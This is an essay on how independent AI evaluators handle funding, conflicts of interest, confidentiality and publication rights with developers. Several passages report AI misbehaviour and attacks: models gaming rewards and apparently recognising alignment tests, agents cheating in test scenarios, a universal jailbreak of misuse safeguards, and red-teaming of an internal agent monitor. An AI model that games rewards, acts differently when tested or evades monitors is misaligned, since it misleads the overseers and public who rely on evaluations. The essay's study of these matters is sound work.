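# Norms for independent AI evaluators dealing with the developers they assess

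## Who tests AI systems from outside, and how their findings are dismissed

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system, or the review of safety claims about it, by people outside the company that built it. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software, look for security holes and work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their systems before release and publish some of the results. Outsiders test the same systems because a developer can gain or lose money and reputation depending on the results of its own tests.

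The developer often decides what an outside evaluator may see, reads the report before the public does, and knows the system better than anyone likely to criticise it. When it dislikes a finding, it will raise informed objections, and some of them will be correct. Evaluators have begun to work out norms for this relationship, such as who pays and who corrects mistakes, and they can learn from two older trades, consumer testing and software security.

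### What an evaluation measures

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation in the narrow sense, which is a single test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim about risk. An assessment may also draw on documents and interviews. A developer can accept the test results and still reject the assessment.

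The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the four kinds of test that the institute uses. Automated evaluations put many questions or tasks to a model, and a second model grades the answers against an expert-written marking scheme. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute estimates that the light, automated tests take a few days and the deepest work takes several weeks, which is a long time for a company with a planned release date.

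A language model only produces text, so to carry out a task it needs software, called a harness, that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes, keeps its notes and lets it try again after a failure. The harness can decide the result. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a job with a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, but never complete it with a simpler one. The result also depends on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. When the AI Security Institute raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a test of hacking ability, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. A score therefore reflects the model, harness and budget together, and readers need to know all three to understand what the evaluator measured.

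Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's best performance. The methods include rewording the instructions, training the model further on similar tasks (fine-tuning), building a better harness and getting around the safeguards that make a model refuse. With too little elicitation, a dangerous ability stays hidden. But if an evaluator tunes the setup on the same tasks it later scores, the score overstates the model's ability, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

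How much elicitation an evaluator should do depends on the claim it wants to make. To rank two models, it should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget. To estimate the most a model can do, it should build the strongest setup that a capable user might plausibly build, even if no other model gets the same one. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies, offers the useful rule that grading should always be the same across models, while prompting may differ when the aim is to find out what each can do. Two competent evaluators can therefore publish different numbers for one model without either having made a mistake, and the developer can favor whichever it prefers.

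AI models, unlike ordinary products, can recognise a test, which makes their results harder to interpret. This is called evaluation awareness, a term that covers both real and apparent recognition. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway. Apollo also read the records of the model's reasoning and, OpenAI reports, found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, against none in the comparison condition. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo could raise this concern only because OpenAI had let it see the reasoning records, which ordinary customers do not get in full.

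### Four kinds of outside evaluator

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing resources and access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. Few evaluators meet all these conditions, and which ones they fail to meet depends on how they access the system.

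Some evaluators work under agreements that give them privileged access, meaning access that ordinary customers lack, to things such as unreleased models, raw reasoning records or internal documents. The best known is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release, and says that it ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025. Engagements are typically short. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

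Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it will show the material to outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. This is a developer's view of the evaluator's job. The AI Security Institute says one benefit of independence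 is that outsiders can choose which risks to look for, including ones the developer has made no claims about.

Outside testing is easily mistaken for an audit, as METR's early work was. Under its former name, ARC Evals, the group had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In 2024, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The work had been an informal pilot or a research collaboration under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release decision. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. Its later contracts do provide for publication, on terms that have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and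 Barnes published one such assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

Better contracts have not settled whether "audit" is the right word. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in her own name, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Auditors check structured claims using settled methods, and she thinks that, for the risk of losing control of AI, companies do not yet make such claims and the field has no such methods. The AI Security Institute took a similar view of its own tests, judging the science too young for an outsider to certify a system as safe.

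That institute is a government body, another kind of evaluator. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both countries belong to the network behind the NAAIMES guidance, along with the European Union and seven other states. A government body can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, but it depends on developers' cooperation for much of its testing before release. Membership in the network does not give institutes equal roles. Adan and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model.

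University researchers, research groups such as Epoch AI, and the operators of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) mostly work with the access any customer has. They can start without anyone's permission, and a sceptic with the same access can rerun their work. However, they can usually test a model only after its release and see only its inputs and outputs, which Adan and colleagues regard as insufficient for many rigorous audits. This description fits individual studies better than organisations, because one organisation can work with different levels of access. On 5 November 2026 METR published a high-access study of Anthropic's internal research; fifteen days later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's tests of public models.

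Individuals who find flaws have the least standing. A security researcher, student or curious user may find a way around a model's safeguards, perhaps without having set out to evaluate anything. They have no contract and may have broken the terms of service. Researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, and some have called for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that would protect testers who act in good faith.

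### Two older practices

Comparative product testers grade goods for potential buyers. Consumer Reports does this in the United States and Which? in Britain. In Germany it is done by Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that the federal parliament established in 1964 and that has since carried out about 6,800 tests. Its staff buy the products anonymously in shops, and outside laboratories test them to the foundation's specifications. The foundation then publishes verdicts from "very good" to "unsatisfactory" in magazines that carry no advertising. Industry holds six of the eighteen seats on an advisory council that can veto planned projects, but the veto comes before any testing, so it can't be used to suppress a verdict.

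Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a practice from software security for getting flaws fixed before somebody exploits them. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, usually the software's maker, and sometimes goes through a neutral coordinator. The maker investigates and prepares a fix. The flaw is then made public so that users know to update and other engineers can learn from the mistake. Because some makers never fix the flaw, many finders announce a deadline after which they will publish regardless. The process doesn't rate the product as a whole, since even an excellent product can have a serious flaw.

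AI evaluation resembles both because one test can produce both sorts of result. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. There is reason to publish the general result, that experts can defeat these safeguards, because customers and governments can use it. But criminals could use the attack pattern itself, so there is also reason to give the developer time first.

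Neither practice transfers fully to AI evaluation. A magazine can buy a washing machine, but an AI evaluator may want to test a model that is not yet on sale. Working with developers can also lead evaluators to avoid comparisons, which are the entire point of a consumer test. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

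### Five objections to a finding

A developer that wants to dismiss a finding can raise five objections: the evaluator has a conflict of interest, the evaluator tested the wrong system, the method was wrong, nobody consulted the developer, and nobody can check the finding. Later sections test each norm against these objections.

A conflict of interest is the easiest charge to make against an evaluator, since it requires no knowledge of the test. Gyges (2026), a critic with no developer to defend, made it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. A developer facing bad results would look for the opposite bias. It might point to Apollo Research's decision to set up a team selling safety products, starting with tools to monitor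 AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026), because a firm that sells such tools gains when agents look dangerous.

The objection that an evaluator tested the wrong system is often correct. OpenAI wrote that the released version of GPT-4 could work with more text at once and solved some problems better than the versions outside testers had used, so their results could not establish what the public model could do. Waiting to test the final version is not enough either. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught that year's Hugging Face incident, a failure involving OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development.

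Objections to method deserve the most patience because they can improve the finding. METR's first evaluation of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes were reward hacking, meaning that the model had used a shortcut to score without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If METR had published only the larger figure, a critic could have discredited it with a few well-chosen examples. But a developer can object to the method whatever the result. It can say that the evaluator did too little to elicit the model's abilities if the model scores poorly, or that the evaluator put more resources into the attack than a real attacker would if the model's safeguards fail.

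A developer can dismiss a finding by complaining that the evaluators never consulted it. This is a complaint about manners, and it can work even when the finding is right. Suppose a university group publishes a high failure rate, and the developer replies that one email would have revealed a wrong setting in the group's test harness. Readers who can't tell whether the setting matters may still fault the group for not sending the email. Evaluators under contract seldom face this complaint because the developer has usually read their draft, but that closeness makes a charge of conflict of interest more credible.

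The last objection, that nobody can check the finding, applies most to evaluators with the most access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

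## Paying for the work and handling conflicts of interest

Testing an AI system costs money, and its developer usually has the most money and the most immediate use for the result. The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose an evaluator and pay its fee, as companies do with their financial auditors. The budget then grows with the amount of testing, and the business that profits from the product pays for it. But the evaluator will want the developer to hire it again, which creates a conflict of interest.

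*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. This gave the agencies a conflict of interest, because a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency went to another that would give it. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

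*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a more direct comparison by Strobl and Xia, who looked at the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and her colleagues went further by changing who paid the auditors.

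### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the state regulator. The system's formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

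The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked by lottery. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500, with average pay unchanged.

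Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, fifteen of them in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid it and somebody might check its work. The improvement therefore did not come only from the new system attracting more honest firms.

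The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay does little if a factory can add a bribe and nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired.

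The experiment has a serious limit as a guide to AI evaluation. A pollution reading has a right answer that a second laboratory can find with the same equipment a few days later. An AI result also depends on the harness and the elicitation, so paying evaluators for agreement with a re-check could punish an evaluator for drawing out more of the model's ability than the re-check did. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms and a regulator that could close a factory, while few organisations can do the deepest AI testing. The finding that carries over best is that the old safeguards, certificates and compulsory rotation, did not produce honest reports while the factory chose and paid the auditor.

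### A shared fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the nearest AI equivalent of Gujarat's central pool. The leading companies would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

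Koivula and Tlaie hoped that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want a law requiring the companies to pay, because a voluntary fund lasts only as long as they are willing to support it. Their example is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million for six years into a trust that it cannot revoke, and the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. The board still depends on Meta to add more money. By contrast, American public companies must pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and face legal action if they refuse.

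Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. An evaluator's pay could not depend on a favourable result. Nor could it rise with the number of failures found, since a developer could then say that the evaluator had sought out failures for the money. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

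Some of the benefit may be possible without a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm still pays. This prevents the firm from shopping for a lenient reviewer. Letting firms choose their reviewers may do more harm than having firms pay them, but the Gujarat trial can't show whether it does, because it changed both at once.

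A fund would solve less in AI than it did in Gujarat. The developer would still control access to the unreleased model, the internal documents and the staff who can explain them, and could give more access to evaluators it liked. The fund's managers would also need enough technical knowledge to choose evaluators well, and many people with that knowledge have worked for the companies or hope to.

### Donations and public money

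METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies building the most advanced AI.

METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees appears to have become stricter. Barnes, METR's founder, described a policy under which it would consider donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. That policy allowed for a large conflict of interest, because employees often own shares in their company and can gain from a mild report even if nobody at the company asked them to donate. But refusing the gifts leaves METR with less money to compete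 with these same companies for researchers, and Barnes says their pay offers make recruiting harder.

Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support outside testing. Size is now less of a problem, at least for METR. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than the proposed fund would collect from any one company. A smaller or less famous evaluator can't count on raising that much, and donors can always lose interest.

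Depending on donors also creates conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000 to the research group and gives the amount for nearly all of them. About 95% of the listed money came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. A developer could argue that a group so dependent on one donor will avoid conclusions the donor dislikes. Epoch responds to this concern by asking, before it takes on paid work, whether it will have full editorial control over anything published. The best protection is probably to have several donors who disagree about AI, though evaluators can't control who is willing to fund them.

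Public funding replaces commercial pressure on evaluators with political pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. National rivalry is harder to guard against. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has tested Chinese models, and a Chinese developer with poor results can reply that the United States wants its own companies to win. This reply doesn't show that any result is wrong, but CAISI can't answer it by showing that it has no financial conflicts of interest. A better response would be to publish enough of the tasks and outputs for testers in a third country to repeat the work.

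Evaluators could also take joint funding from parties with opposing interests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees judge its research independently of these sponsors, so neither side can easily claim that the other bought the result.

### Sales to readers, and free use of models

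Stiftung Warentest carries no advertising, so a manufacturer can't punish a bad grade by cancelling an advertisement. It buys products anonymously, which avoids free samples and stops manufacturers from picking out an unusually good unit for it to test. BEUC, the European consumer federation, says the foundation also uses services undercover.

An AI evaluator would find it hard to fund itself by selling reports to readers. People will pay for a test that helps them choose a washing machine costing several hundred euros, but a warning that a model could help criminals is most useful when everyone can read it for free. The most likely paying readers are investors and businesses that use AI. Epoch already consults for Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, and does research for Sequoia Capital's equities fund. These customers want accurate information, but they may also own shares that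 rise or fall with the findings.

Free samples are a more immediate problem because AI evaluators routinely accept the equivalent. METR takes what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers and uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes named free model access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. If a developer stopped providing it, METR's costs would rise on many projects, including some unrelated to that developer.

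For models already on sale, the remedy is to pay the normal price. Donors can help. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 specifically for computing. If an evaluator accepts free usage anyway, it should publish the market value, since readers can't judge the size of a gift from the word "significant". An unreleased model has no normal price. Access to it is itself valuable, so an evaluator that refuses every dollar from a developer may still fear losing that access.

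### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing.

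Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not say who owned the problems or who could see the answers. That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. The contract only partly explains why they didn't know, because it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and many had never heard even that. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal.

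Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was verbal. Critics could now ask whether o3 had seen the answers, and Epoch had no independent result to show them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the unfinished set. The secrecy OpenAI had asked for therefore harmed OpenAI itself, because it cast doubt on a result that may have been sound.

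Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without waiting for a complaint. It would give OpenAI the questions for the 50 held-out problems but keep the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer considered this inadequate because OpenAI would still own the questions and see them in advance. His objection has merit, since withholding the solutions stops a developer from copying them, but not from hiring mathematicians to solve the questions or training a model on similar ones. A stronger design would withhold the entire held-out set from the sponsor until after the test.

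Epoch AI now keeps a permanent notice on the benchmark's page stating that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also lists its paid projects for developers, including evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI. Readers can therefore learn about the conflict before they use a score, but OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors.

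### Ranking your own customers

The security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan also sells services to some of the developers it ranks. Its funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers private attacks on their models, comparisons with competitors, and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that a developer publishes about a new model. Zico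 Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is also a member of OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

Two of the three named customers have models with low cheating rates, and the two models at the bottom come from companies that the announcement doesn't name. This is weak evidence of bias. OpenAI and Anthropic may have built agents that cheat less, perhaps partly because they paid for testing and fixed what it found. Gray Swan, like Apollo Research, also has a reason to exaggerate, since it sells a product that monitors agents. But a developer at the bottom of the table could use these facts to dismiss its score without discussing any of the scenarios.

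Koivula and Tlaie cite a much worse conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan has done anything similar, and its customers give it technical knowledge that a complete outsider would lack. If it wants to keep both businesses, it could mark its customers in the ranking itself and pay a group with no commercial ties to rerun a random sample of the scenarios, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings.

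### Disclosing a conflict or removing it

METR says it will mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. The order matters because disclosure alone is a weak remedy. Readers learn that a finding may be biased, but not by how much or, sometimes, in which direction.

Everyone involved in the Gujarat audits knew who paid for them, and regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The auditors were dishonest even though the conflict of interest was widely known. Because the regulator knew about the problem, it treated the reports as useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them as a formality, so an accurate report had little more effect than a false one. A developer that wants to dismiss an AI evaluation would benefit if evaluations were treated the same way.

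Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that is right, an evaluator can be sincere about its independence and still favour the company it works with. The Gujarat results are more hopeful because they show that different incentives can change what the same audit firms report.

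Disclosure is still necessary, even though it gives critics material. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure when complaining about METR's social ties to AI companies. But if an evaluator doesn't disclose a connection, somebody else may reveal it, as happened with FrontierMath, and readers will wonder what else is missing. The disclosure should appear with the finding, give amounts, and describe any special access.

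An evaluator can remove some conflicts of interest itself. Koivula and Tlaie point out that technical staff may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An evaluator can keep staff who hold such shares off work on their former employer, and can require anyone who begins job talks with a company to leave its assessment. Conflicts from the evaluator's own investments are even easier to remove. Epoch discloses that it puts part of its funds into AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that the gains would pay for more research in the situations where its work matters most. The hedge is sensible, but it means Epoch can profit when AI companies do well. Epoch could exclude any company whose models it tests and still keep most of the hedge.

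## Agreeing on scope, confidentiality and the right to publish

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still has to sign an agreement before it can test an unreleased model or read internal documents. The agreement usually covers what the evaluator may examine, how long it has, what it must keep secret, who approves its report and whether the developer can withdraw. Security testers settle such terms in writing before they attack a client's systems, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI evaluators should do the same.

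Evaluators and developers seldom bargain as equals. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate with four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but a smaller evaluator may have to sign whatever the developer's lawyers send. Readers generally don't see the contract, so they can judge its clauses only from what the evaluator discloses.

### Scope and time

A weak scope clause gives the evaluator one version of one model and a closed list of questions. A stronger clause names a subject, such as how a company controls the AI agents it uses internally, and lets the evaluator investigate it through computer systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, with a procedure for requesting more. The developer would grant each request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would tell the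 evaluator. The procedure probably matters more than the initial access, because nobody can predict every document that will be important.

Readers can judge the scope clause if the evaluator's report lists the topics left out and who excluded them. Without that list, they can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong with, say, a company's monitoring or had no permission to look at it.

A fixed period of access lets both sides plan, but the evaluator may run out of time, and the deadline discourages it from following up unexpected results. A flexible period ends when the evaluator has completed certain tests or gathered enough evidence, but the two sides may disagree about when that is. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because AI companies change their models and internal tools so often that findings soon go out of date. They compare it to resident inspection in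 other American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and a banking regulator has staff permanently inside banks with assets above $500 billion. Those inspectors have access by law, but an AI evaluator can stay only as long as the company allows.

The timing of a review can also bias what the public learns. If a developer decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them when it expects good results. Holding reviews on a regular schedule or after an agreed trigger, such as a serious incident, reduces this problem, although evaluators may depend on the developer to report the trigger. Evaluators should therefore publish the dates of access and who chose them.

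### Confidentiality on both sides

A broad non-disclosure agreement can cover everything an evaluator learns, as METR's did in the early work described in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. A better clause specifies which kinds of information are secret, lets the evaluator discuss that information once it is public, and always allows it to describe the terms of the work. Readers should look for that description in a report, because without it they can't know what the evaluator had to leave out.

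Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. METR warns them that confirming they lack access to something can give information away, and cautions them against mistakenly betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

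Without strict confidentiality rules, developers would be unlikely to share their secrets with evaluators. But these rules may leave the outsiders who know most about a company's AI least able to discuss it in public. If an executive makes a misleading claim, evaluators can respond only with public evidence, so their silence doesn't mean they agree.

Evaluators also have information to keep confidential. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that when evaluators lack adequate privacy, their independence and results are hard to trust fully. A developer that sees the test questions could train a model on them, which was the concern about FrontierMath. It could also prepare its answers if it watched an investigation in progress and learned which documents interested the investigators.

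Evaluators who work inside a company may have to follow its security measures. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed laptops, activity logs, limits on taking copies away, and rules for storing or deleting evaluators' notes. They warn that too much control over the notes could undermine the evaluator's independence. One option they give is escrow, in which a third party holds sensitive material under agreed rules. An evaluator that works on a developer's machines should at least tell readers whether the developer could see its notes and queries.

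### Approval, redaction and exit

A publication veto lets the developer stop a report for any reason. A right of redaction lets the developer remove specific confidential information, but the evaluator still publishes the rest. A right of reply lets the developer point out mistakes and ask for changes, and the evaluator decides whether to make them.

The broadest redaction rights cover anything that isn't already public. Charnock and colleagues describe a narrower version proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This is a good rule with one large gap, because almost everything about how a company trains its models is commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for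 its removals from METR's October 2026 assessment.

A redaction statement tells readers whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with one, which says that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, so readers could wrongly take the statement to mean that almost nothing was missing. METR left the statement unqualified because it judged these details less important, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. A redaction statement also can't cover anything the developer never showed the evaluator.

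The last clause concerns withdrawal. METR let each company leave the *Frontier Risk Report* without public notice at any point before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Such an exit can bias the published assessment. Suppose five companies join and one leaves after reading a damaging private report. The public then sees an assessment of the other four, which look better as a group than all five did, and has no reason to suspect that a company left.

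Charnock and colleagues describe a less harmful exit clause, under which the developer could still block the findings but the evaluator would publish the purpose and dates of the work. Readers would then wonder why the company had left, which would give it a reason to stay. The authors say this option might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they prefer a guarantee that developers can't block findings at all. Readers can't tell from a list of participants whether a company has left silently, so they depend on the evaluator to reveal that the clause exists, as METR did.

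### METR's agreements from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has disclosed enough about its agreements for outsiders to follow how they changed. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 began with a note on independence, in which METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website. Lawyers might well check a report for trade secrets, but communications staff manage a company's public image, and giving them the power to approve a report invites the suspicion that they used it to protect that image.

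Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions. In answer to a reader's question, he listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. METR could have included this list in the report. It is more useful than a general assurance because readers can consider for themselves whether the missing items could have mattered.

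The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, carried a similar note. It also shows how confidentiality can weaken an argument without changing its conclusions. METR relied on a table of assurances from OpenAI, which it assumed were true without verifying them. These included that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. For the assumptions behind METR's forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might soon become, the table records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information, so readers knew that the forecast depended on something they could not see.

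The *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had much better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning records, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report. METR then wrote the public report, which nobody outside METR had to approve. The companies received a draft as advance notice one week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

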